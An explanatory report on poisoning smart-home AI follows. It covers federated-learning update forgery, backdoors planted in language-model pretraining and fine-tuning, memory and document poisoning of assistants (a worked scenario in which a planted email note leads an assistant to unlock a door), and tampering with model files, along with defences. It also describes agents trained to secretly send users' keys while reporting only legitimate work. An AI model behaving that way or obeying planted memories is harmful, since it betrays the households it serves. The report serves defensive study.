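The attacks on homes and home-like devices described here were all research, including those on the heating controller in ten English homes. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues document did not involve home products. This is only weak evidence that homes have not been attacked, because a thermostat with a poisoned schedule looks much like one that has learned badly. A family is likely to reset it, and then nobody has the evidence to tell an attack from a fault.

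## Poisoning a model trained by many homes

In federated learning, many homes train and use one shared model, so an attacker who controls one home can affect the heating in thousands of others. If a thermostat learns only from its own household, a poisoned schedule affects only that house.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method for phones, which hold photographs and messages that are often too private to collect. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

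1. The maker's server picks some of the devices at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen device trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. The device sends back its update, which is the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The data itself stays in the home.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

Devices with more data count for more in the average:

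w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here w stands for the model's weights, Δ_k for the update from home k, n_k for the number of examples that home trained on, and n for the total across all homes in the round. A home with 200 recorded evenings has twice the influence of a home with 100.

Few consumer products are known to train this way. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, and Apple's Siri, which uses federated learning for speech recognition. It lists no other home assistants, and no locks, cameras or thermostats. For those devices, federated poisoning is still mostly a risk in designs that researchers are testing, such as the shared energy forecasts of Sievers and colleagues.

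### Poisoned data and forged updates

An attacker who controls a home's data doesn't need to tamper with the device's software. If a houseguest keeps turning the heating down, for example, the thermostat correctly computes an update from misleading data. An attacker who breaks into the thermostat can skip the training and send any numbers as the update.

Forged updates are more powerful than false data because training limits the effect that data can have on an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that contains the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. The function's slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a slope of −39, but a forger can write that value directly into the update. The forger also sees the current model whenever the server picks the compromised device, and can adapt the next forgery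 to it.

### Twenty homes and one attacker

Suppose 20 homes with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and the model has a single weight. Nineteen homes send an update of +1. The attacker wants the average to be −1, so the forged update x must satisfy

(19 × 1 + x) / 20 = −1

which gives x = −39. With plain averaging, one home can get any result it likes by sending a large enough number.

The attacker could also lie about how much data it has, because the server never sees the data. If the honest homes have 50 examples each and the attacker claims to have 950, the forged update gets half the weight in the average, so −3 is enough. An attacker who only poisons data can get a similar advantage by generating many examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each device could contribute was highly effective against data poisoning.

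### Rules that limit a bad update

Robust aggregation means combining updates in a way that limits the influence of a few bad ones. The simplest method, norm clipping, shrinks any update that is too large. Real updates contain many numbers (one of the models that McMahan and colleagues trained had about 1.7 million weights), so the server measures an update's size by its norm, ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. With a limit of τ, each update becomes

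Δ × min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

If τ is 1, the attacker's −39 shrinks to −1 and the average is (19 − 1) / 20 = 0.9. The attacker has slowed the learning by a tenth, but would need to control more than half of the homes to reverse it.

The median takes the middle value for each weight separately, which here is 1. The trimmed mean also works on one weight at a time. It sorts the N values, drops a share β from each end and averages the rest:

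(sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × N)

With β at 5%, the server drops the −39 and one of the +1s. The other 18 values average 1.

Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects at most f attackers among N homes, it

1. calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates,
2. adds up each update's distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and
3. adopts the update with the lowest total and ignores all the others.

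With f set to 1, each honest update scores 0 and the forged one scores 17 × 40², or 27,200. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of what the homes have learned.

FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, combines several of these ideas. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server

1. groups the updates by the angles between them and discards those that point in an unusual direction,
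2. clips the rest to the median size,
3. averages them, and
4. adds a small amount of random noise to disrupt whatever is left of a backdoor.

### Honest homes that look like attackers

Now suppose there is no attacker, but eight of the 20 homes belong to people who work nights. Their routines are the reverse of everyone else's, so their homes send −1 based on genuine data.

| Rule | One attacker sends −39 | Eight night-shift homes send −1 |
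|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | 0.2 |
| Norm clipping, limit 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1 | 0.22 |
| Krum, one attacker expected | 1 | 1 |
| FLAME, before noise | 1 | 1 |

The median, Krum and FLAME produce the same model they would without the night-shift homes. The trimmed mean keeps most of those homes' influence only because it drops just one value at each end, to guard against a single attacker. If the server dropped eight to guard against eight attackers, the result would again be 1.

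This happens with real data too. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on an image recognition task with 1,000 devices whose data differed. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean each reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum probably does worse partly because it uses one device's update and discards the variety in the others.

Differences between homes also make forged updates harder to detect. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) warns that these differences undermine robust aggregation. The MinMax attack makes the forged update as harmful as possible while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If the honest updates range from 0.9 to 1.1, the attacker can go no lower than 0.9, but if they range from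 −1 to 3, the attacker can send −1.

A server can reduce this problem by comparing each home's updates with its earlier ones. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such defence, FLDetector, which predicts each device's next update and removes devices whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. In an image recognition test, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 96.7% to zero without reducing accuracy on clean data. The check should accept a family that always works nights, but it might wrongly remove one whose routine has just changed, such as a family with a new baby.

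Other defences do reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report that SparseFed, which clips updates and then applies only the largest changes, lowered accuracy on clean images from 90% to 87%.

### Encrypted updates

These rules require the server to examine individual updates, which can expose private information. McMahan and colleagues note that in one simple kind of text model, an update can reveal exactly which words somebody has typed.

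In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct devices' data from their updates. The similarity score between the reconstructions and the originals was 0.78 for plain updates but only 0.07 for encrypted ones. An attacker could also tell whether a particular item had been in the training data 82% of the time with plain updates and 51% of the time with encrypted ones, which is little better than guessing.

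With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In the 20-home example, that sum is −20. The server could not detect the −39, because 20 honest homes that each sent −1 would have produced the same total. It also could not sort the updates or measure the distances between them. The maker could program each device to clip its own update before encrypting it, but a compromised device could skip that step.

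SecureDyn-FL uses an auditor, separate from the server, that the families have to trust. The auditor groups the updates statistically, measures how far each one is from the normal pattern, and rejects the suspicious ones.

Encryption is also slow. With a 2,048-bit key, each operation took about a tenth of a second on the computer that Soomro and colleagues used. At that speed, encrypting a million weights one at a time would take more than a day, and a smart plug's processor is far weaker. The researchers' system therefore removes some of the weights and stores the rest less precisely before encrypting them.

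### How the defences compare

Researchers often test a new defence against only a few attacks. Zhang and colleagues built the FLPoison benchmark to compare 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. It covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and type of data split. Eight attacks forge updates, mostly to ruin the model's accuracy. The other seven start from poisoned data and aim to cause particular mistakes, mostly through backdoors, and some also manipulate the update. In one of the two training methods, 4 of 20 simulated devices were malicious.

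The table gives average results for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. Without an attack, average accuracy was about 95% on the digits and 71% on the photographs.

| Defence | Digits: accuracy under forged updates | Digits: success of targeted attacks | Photographs: accuracy under forged updates | Photographs: success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
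| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 67.4% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |

Norm clipping helped against forged updates but did almost nothing against targeted attacks. A backdoor can work with updates of normal size, so a size limit may never affect it. Krum was much better at stopping targeted attacks, but on the digits it was less accurate under forged updates than plain averaging. The trimmed mean did poorly on nearly every measure, although it handled the 20-home example perfectly. In that example the attacker sends one extreme number, while several of the benchmark's attacks stay close to the range of honest updates.

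FLTrust protected accuracy best. Its server trains a model on a small clean dataset and compares the direction of each home's update with that of the server's update. It weights each home's update by the cosine of the angle between the two, or by zero if the cosine is negative. To use FLTrust, a thermostat maker would need clean data that represented its customers, including those who work nights.

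All of the defences were less effective against forged updates when data differed between devices, and only FLTrust kept average accuracy at around 80%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defences are robust when data differs in this way, as it does in real homes.

### Poisoning a home's intrusion detector

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for signs that somebody has taken over a device. An attacker who can poison it may be able to hide other attacks. In 2020, Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* that compromised home devices could poison a detector by slowly adding malicious traffic to the data that a home's gateway learned from. The attackers did not have to break into the gateway.

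SecureDyn-FL is a recent attempt to protect such detectors. Soomro and colleagues simulated 20 clients, 10% to 50% of them malicious, using recorded traffic from nine commercial devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE malware. When half the clients were malicious and their data was uneven, an undefended system classified 1.5% of the targeted traffic correctly, compared with 99.5% for SecureDyn-FL. However, the mathematical argument for its robustness assumes that attackers are in the minority, so an even split is at the limit of what it covers.

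In another test, half of the clients had only normal traffic in their training data and the other half had only attacks, much as some homes never suffer a break-in. The malicious clients labelled attack traffic as harmless. Plain averaging still had an accuracy of 92.6%, and the attack succeeded 13.7% of the time. With the trimmed mean, accuracy fell to 53.1% and the attack succeeded every time. The detector scored zero for finding attacks, so it had apparently learned to label everything harmless. The trimmed mean may have discarded the values that honest clients had learned from attacks because they were extreme. SecureDyn-FL had an accuracy of 98.1% and cut the attack's success rate to 7.4%.

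SecureDyn-FL did worse than FLTrust when the malicious clients all sent the same poisoned model. The attack succeeded 4.1% of the time against SecureDyn-FL and 1% of the time against FLTrust.

Soomro and colleagues also assume that malicious clients do not work together or adapt to the defence. The first assumption doesn't fit a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The researchers designed their system for a few participants that have plenty of computing power and all take part in every round, so a maker would have to change it before using it with thousands of cheap cameras.

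### How many homes could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research greatly exaggerates the threat. Earlier studies of attacks that aim to ruin a model's accuracy typically assume the attacker controls 20 to 50% of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean hijacking 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attacks that poison data, and 0.01% for attacks that forge updates, which require breaking into the device's software. They add that anybody with a huge botnet could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

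They then tested attacks at those levels against plain averaging, with simulated populations of 1,000 to 34,000 devices. On a handwriting dataset, poisoned data lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Forged updates from one device in 10,000 lowered it to 73.4%, which is still a serious loss. But with simple defences such as norm clipping, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of the devices were malicious.

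Their argument about cost, which puts the price of a device at about $25, is weaker for small manufacturers. At that price, buying 0.1% of a billion phones would cost $25 million, but buying 0.1% of 20,000 connected cameras would cost $500. An attacker could buy a tenth of the cameras for $50,000.

Compromising many devices at once could cost an attacker even less. Cameras of the same model usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. These cameras would also train the shared model together, so a botnet with a tiny share of the world's devices could control a large share of those from one maker. Shejwalkar and colleagues count on defences such as Android's checks for tampered phones, but many cheap home devices lack them.

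Even so, a malicious device can't affect the model until the server picks it for a training round. If 20 of 20,000 cameras are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about one round in 20 will include any of them. Updates from the other cameras can repair much of the damage in the rounds between. If the attacker controls 2,000 of the cameras, an average of five will take part in each round.

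Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on general accuracy. To reduce accuracy, an attacker's updates have to outweigh those from honest homes, which improve it. Honest updates do less to counteract a backdoor, because honest homes rarely have data containing the trigger. The Neurotoxin attack helps a backdoor survive later rounds of training by changing mainly the weights that honest devices seldom update.

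However, Bhagoji and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that poisoning with false labels can be largely ineffective in federated learning because averaging dilutes it. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary label flipping had average success rates of only 26.6% on the digits and 9.1% on the photographs, but a standard backdoor, which also uses false labels, succeeded 73.3% and 74.2% of the time. A forger can also undo the dilution by multiplying the update by the number of participants, unless the server clips the update.

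The backdoor results do not show what would happen with a realistic share of malicious devices. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attackers, they tested 5, 10 and 24 malicious devices out of 50. The smallest share, 10%, is 100 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical limit for data poisoning. At that limit, averaging would dilute a backdoor far more. A botnet that had taken over one model of camera could plausibly reach 10%, but the owner of a single malicious thermostat would have to register large numbers of fake devices to do so. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that makers keep fake accounts out, and argue that a maker who can't should fix that before using federated learning.

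## Poisoning what a language-model assistant learns and remembers

The example household's voice assistant contains a language model that learns from text, much of it written by strangers. An attacker can corrupt that text in four places.

In pretraining, the maker trains the model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, the maker trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as spoken requests paired with the right device commands. The finished assistant can look things up in documents and save facts about the family in a long-term memory without changing the model's weights.

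| Store | Who can write to it | How long damage lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes pages that the maker collects | As long as the maker uses the model, and possibly its successors | Retrain without the bad pages, or train further on clean data, which may fail |
| Fine-tuning examples | The maker's staff and contractors, and any AI model that generates examples | Until the maker replaces the model | Fine-tune again from a clean copy |
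| Retrieved documents | The family, and whoever wrote the documents | Until somebody corrects or deletes the document | Delete it, along with its entry in the search index |
| Long-term memory | Residents and guests, and indirectly anyone whose text the assistant reads | Until the memory expires or somebody deletes it | Delete it and undo whatever the assistant did because of it |

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

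*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. Even 0.1% would be an impractical amount for a large model. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

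The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This differs from the homecoming example, where 400 true arrivals instead of 20 would have cut the effect of the five false ones from an hour to less than four minutes. Ordinary text, like the data from honest homes in federated learning, rarely contains the trigger, so it probably does little to counteract a backdoor. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out.

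However, gibberish is a simple behaviour that would make an assistant briefly useless but would not open a door. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

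Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands) do something more dangerous, which was to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put models of up to 4 billion weights through clean fine-tuning and two further stages of training. The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents.

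Poisoning 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, did work. The trigger was a file path in the user's own request that contained a particular company's name. The largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, and in 50.9% of single attempts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5%.

So the number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what they want the model to do. Two findings are still bad news for makers. The attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. It also worked far better when the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations with an assistant, and prose is harder to filter out. An attacker might target a home assistant in the same way by publishing many fake manuals and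 forum posts about one brand of lock, with the brand's name as the trigger, though nobody has demonstrated this.

### Fine-tuning on home commands

Fine-tuning data is smaller and fewer people can reach it, but some of it is now generated by other models. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), a large cloud model generates vague household commands and labels each with the devices it might involve, chosen from the 39 in a simulated home. A small model in the home then learns from these examples. Anyone who corrupted the cloud model's output could teach the small model to treat "the parcel is here" as a request involving the front-door lock.

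Here too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a similar backdoor in models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

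Training an agent to take hidden actions requires more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do what the user asked and also, once the system date reached 2026, to send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker. The agents' replies mentioned only the legitimate work. Across 161 training runs, the attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it commonly worked from about 1,000. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger, which would make it easier to catch. In this study the attacker published the finished model, but the thresholds should also be relevant to a maker who buys training examples from outside.

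A maker can't rely on inspecting training examples one at a time to catch poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set that failed to plant a backdoor on its own could succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples that only the trigger separated the two kinds of behaviour.

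Further training disables some backdoors but not others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean human preferences switched off a backdoor from fine-tuning. But in a 1-billion-weight model tested in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attack success rate was 84% before safety training and 86% after it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple backdoor mostly vanished from a 1.5-billion-weight model after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last survived almost intact. If the maker has kept a clean copy of the model, restoring it is safer than trying to train the backdoor away.

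### Documents the assistant looks up

Amazon suggests that customers ask Alexa+, its language-model assistant, what their homeowners' association allows instead of searching the association's documents. Families choose which documents to give the assistant but rarely write them. If a downloaded router manual contained a false instruction to re-enter the Wi-Fi password on a certain website, the assistant could repeat it as its own advice.

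To find a relevant passage, many assistants turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and pick the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, show how an attacker can exploit this without seeing the system. The attacker guesses a set T of likely questions and scores a draft text p by its average similarity to them:

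score(p) = (1 / |T|) × Σ cos(E(p), E(q))

Here E turns text into a list of numbers, q is each question in T, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The attacker rewrites the draft until the score is high enough. Torres and colleagues used the method against assistants' memories, but it also applies to any store that an assistant searches this way.

A poisoned document is easy to remove once somebody has found it, but the assistant may already have copied the false claim into its memory, and that problem is harder to fix.

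### How a false memory opens the door

Alexa+ users can ask the assistant to remember something, ask about it later and correct it, with no limit on the number of notes, according to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*. The assistant also learns their preferences by asking questions, according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*. Other assistants automatically select what to save from the text they read, so someone who has never spoken to one can poison its memory.

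Suppose the example household has such an assistant, and that it can read email and open the smart lock without a code.

1. An attacker emails the family a notice from a made-up dog-walking company. Among the prices and opening hours is a statement that Daniel, its walker, has the family's permission to enter.
2. A parent asks for a summary of the day's email, so the assistant reads the statement.
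3. The assistant judges it useful and saves a note: Daniel, the dog walker, may always be let in. The note does not record that the claim came from an email.
4. The parent deletes the email, and for nine days nothing happens.
5. A man rings the doorbell and gives his name as Daniel. The assistant searches its memory and finds the note.
6. The assistant takes the note for the family's own wish and unlocks the door.

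The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the memory, retrieves it at the right moment and acts on it:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each probability were 90%, the whole attack would succeed 73% of the time. Even a very high rate of saving false memories is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Attackers can improve their odds by designing the attack for all the stages together. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), this raised the rate at which agents used the false memory by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method.

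### What the 2026 studies found

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured the stages separately on six models. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and computer code, then gave the documents to the assistants. To find wording that worked across many documents, they had one language model propose versions and another explain why the unsuccessful ones failed. Some of the false memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others were meant to change what the assistant did with its tools.

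The table shows results for assistants that decide for themselves what to save. The fourth column covers later tasks related to the false memory. The last column shows how often the models saved false memories about actions after the researchers improved the models' instructions and the attacker adapted.

| Model | Saved: preferences and beliefs | Saved: actions | Acted on once retrieved: actions | Saved despite better instructions: actions |
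|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% | 4.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about actions, but it usually obeyed one that was already in its memory. Across all stages combined, between 3% and 66% of the attacks on actions succeeded, depending on the model. The assistants retrieved 94 to 98% of the false memories about actions when the later request was related, but only 13 to 18% when it was unrelated. The family's assistant would therefore probably retrieve the note about Daniel when he rang the bell, but not when the family asked for a recipe.

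The researchers also took attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These results show that the attack works on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

In June, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared two personal AI agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same language model. They describe four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

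- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent has standing orders to save whatever seems important.
- A long conversation fills the available space, and the agent condenses it into a summary.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

HERMES saved the false content in 66.7% of tests and OpenClaw in 34.3%. The saved content then influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in HERMES and 17.4% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the design of their memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search.

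In July, Torres and colleagues described an attack they call GhostWriter. They sent false information by email or calendar invitation to five memory systems, each run on four language models. The systems saved it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Politely worded false facts were much less effective at making an agent exceed limits its user had set, such as never sending an email without review. A family that had told its assistant to ask before unlocking the door would therefore have some protection against the note about Daniel.

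All three studies used simulated tasks or the researchers' own accounts, and none tested a home assistant with a real lock. Dash and colleagues also cite an earlier case involving Google's Gemini. Outside research, Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026) counts more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opens an assistant with a request already filled in, including a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A burglar could use the same method, although these prompts were attempts at advertising and Microsoft's count does not show how many worked.

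### Filters and what they cost

Better instructions are the easiest defence to add. The most effective ones that Pulipaka and colleagues tested told the model when not to form memories from outside text, and the researchers refined them automatically against attacks. The models still saved what users directly asked them to save. The instructions cut Kimi's rate of saving false memories about actions to 2.5%, but an attacker who adapted to them brought it back up to 37.5%.

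Filters designed to catch prompt injection look for instructions, so they often miss a plain false statement. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation and 43% of those without. When Torres and colleagues tested the same filter with another model, the gap was wider, at 85% and 6%.

Torres and colleagues therefore built a filter that judges each memory before saving it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a language model scores the memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), reliability (r), how well it can identify the source (o), and type (t), where an instruction scores 1 and a fact 0. The filter saves the memory only if

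0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t × (1 − o) < 0.6

An instruction to let Daniel in, from an unknown sender with a source score of 0.2, scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in the second test, so the filter rejects it. If the attacker rewrites it as a statement that Daniel is one of the family's regular visitors, the model may score it as a fact, which makes the result 0. If the memory also looks useful enough to score 1 for u, it passes the first test with 0.6, even if its reliability is zero.

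The strictest level also checks directly whether a memory could do harm, and rejects it if the result is bad enough, whatever the other scores. With three of the four language models, this level cut the share of attacks that got into memory to an average of 15%. With the fourth, a small Llama model of the kind that might run on a home hub, 77% got through. A second check on retrieved memories brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama.

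The filter made the assistant only slightly less useful. For one memory system that the researchers describe in detail, the similarity between the assistant's answers and the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the assistant chose the right tool about as often as before. However, the test covered one simulated week of office work, and the attackers did not know about the filter. The filter also needs extra calls to a language model, which could slow a spoken reply.

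### Protecting a household's memory

The remaining defences are supported more by reasoning than by tests. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that the assistant can give less weight to memories from untrusted sources. With the note about Daniel, the assistant would see that the permission came from an unknown sender. If the family later discovered the fraud, they could delete every memory from that sender at once. The assistant has to keep this record when it condenses a conversation or merges two memories, which is when current systems tend to lose it. Homes also have a problem that is less common in offices, because a guest who speaks to the kitchen speaker may count as a user, and Torres and colleagues' filter gives users its highest trust score.

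Having the assistant ask before it saves a memory would stop many attacks, but people say yes out of habit. One attack that Dash and colleagues tested waits for an ordinary agreeable answer from the user and uses it as the signal to save a false memory. OpenClaw saved the false memory 68% of the time and HERMES 76%. A useful confirmation would show the exact memory and its source in the phone app, outside the conversation. Asking only about memories that involve money, access or safety would keep the number of questions bearable.

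The best protection in Daniel's case is to store facts separately from permissions. The assistant could remember that he walks the dog on Tuesdays, while the list of people who may enter stays in the lock's own settings, which the assistant can read but not change. A false memory could then cause the assistant to make mistakes, but not to unlock the door. This is less convenient because a parent could no longer add a visitor by mentioning them in conversation. It also doesn't protect against false information that the assistant can use without permission, such as a new phone number for the family's plumber.

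A maker can add a monitor that checks each action before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built one for computer commands. It caught every copy of the one malicious command they tested, but wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At 50 commands a day, that would mean nearly one false alarm daily. A maker would also have to retrain the monitor to assess whether a household action, such as unlocking a door, made sense.

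Making memories expire limits how long an attacker can wait between planting a false one and exploiting it. If permissions for visitors expired after a day, the note would have been useless by the time Daniel arrived, although the attacker could send another email on the morning of the visit. The limit has to depend on the type of memory, because a child's nut allergy should not expire. It should also be counted from the date the memory was saved, because if every use renewed a memory, a false one that was used regularly would never expire.

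Residents can review their Remember This notes in the Alexa app's privacy menu and archive them one at a time or all at once, according to Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+*. The list helps most after something strange has happened. Few people will read through hundreds of notes looking for a false one, and the note about Daniel would look normal to the parent who had not hired the dog walker. Deleting the note also wouldn't take back a door code the assistant had already sent him.

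## Altering or replacing a trained model

An attacker who can access a trained model can change or replace its file without having to poison the training data. The new behaviour starts as soon as a device loads the file.

### The route from developer to device

Suppose the maker of the example household's camera starts with a general image model from Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone can publish models. The maker's engineers train the model further on pictures of doorsteps, compress it to fit the camera's small chip and put it on the update server. The camera downloads the file, stores it and copies it into working memory each time the camera starts.

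| Step | What an attacker could change | Access required | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Weights, structure or loading code | The developer's computers, or being the developer | Tests for backdoors, though these often fail |
| Public repository | The whole file, or a lookalike under a similar name | The publisher's account, or any account for a lookalike | Comparison with a fingerprint of the file obtained elsewhere |
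| Conversion and compression | Weights, extra layers or settings | The maker's build computer or its conversion software | Repeating the conversion on a separate computer |
| Update server | The file that cameras receive | A login to the server, plus the signing key if cameras check signatures | A failed signature check on the camera |
| Device storage | The stored file | Full rights on the camera, or physical access to its storage chip | A check of the file at startup |
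| Working memory | Individual weights or instructions | A program running on the device | Repeated checks while the model runs |

Compression makes checking harder because it changes nearly every number in the file for legitimate reasons. It typically turns each 32-bit weight into a whole number from −128 to 127, which the device multiplies by a shared scale. Every weight between 2.5 and 3.5 times that scale becomes 3, so many different models round to the same compressed one. An attacker can search among them for a model that behaves well until somebody compresses it, and a maker who tests only the downloaded version would miss the problem. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this attack on language models in 2024.

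An update is only as safe as the receiving device's check on it. NewMaxx (2026) describes two flaws in the Windows updater for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on a home computer. The updater's signature check had no effect, and the other flaw concerned where the updater saved files. Together, the flaws let an attacker silently install a program that kept running.

### Ways of changing the file

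The crudest method is to replace the whole model file. The replacement must accept images of the same size and return results in the same format, or the camera's software will fail. The attacker may not have to build a model, since a burglar could use an early version of the manufacturer's own detector that often missed people at night.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that customises a large model. In one common design, the device adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers, B and A, to a layer's original weights W:

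W_new = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Altering the adapter does not change the large file, so checking only that file will not detect the attack.

An attacker can also insert extra logic into the model's structure. *DeepPayload* (2021) did this to models inside phone apps. The researchers took compiled models apart and added a branch made of a trigger detector and a few ordinary operations. In simplified form, the altered model computes

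output = (1 − d) × f(x) + d × t

where f(x) is the original answer, t is the attacker's answer, and d is close to 1 when the detector finds the trigger and close to 0 otherwise. The original weights all survive, and the attacker doesn't need the data that the model learned from. In tests on five models, with samples from 30 users, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time and reduced accuracy by no more than 1.4%.

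The researchers also found 54 apps on Google Play that were vulnerable to the method, some of them popular or important for security. This count does not show that anyone had attacked them. An attacker would still have to get an altered app onto people's phones, and a maker who compared the model's structure with its own records would see the extra branch.

Some file formats can carry programs as well as numbers. Pickle, long a standard format for models written in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a tampered file runs the attacker's code, even if nobody uses the model afterwards. Newer formats such as Safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and their descriptions, but a backdoor in the numbers still works.

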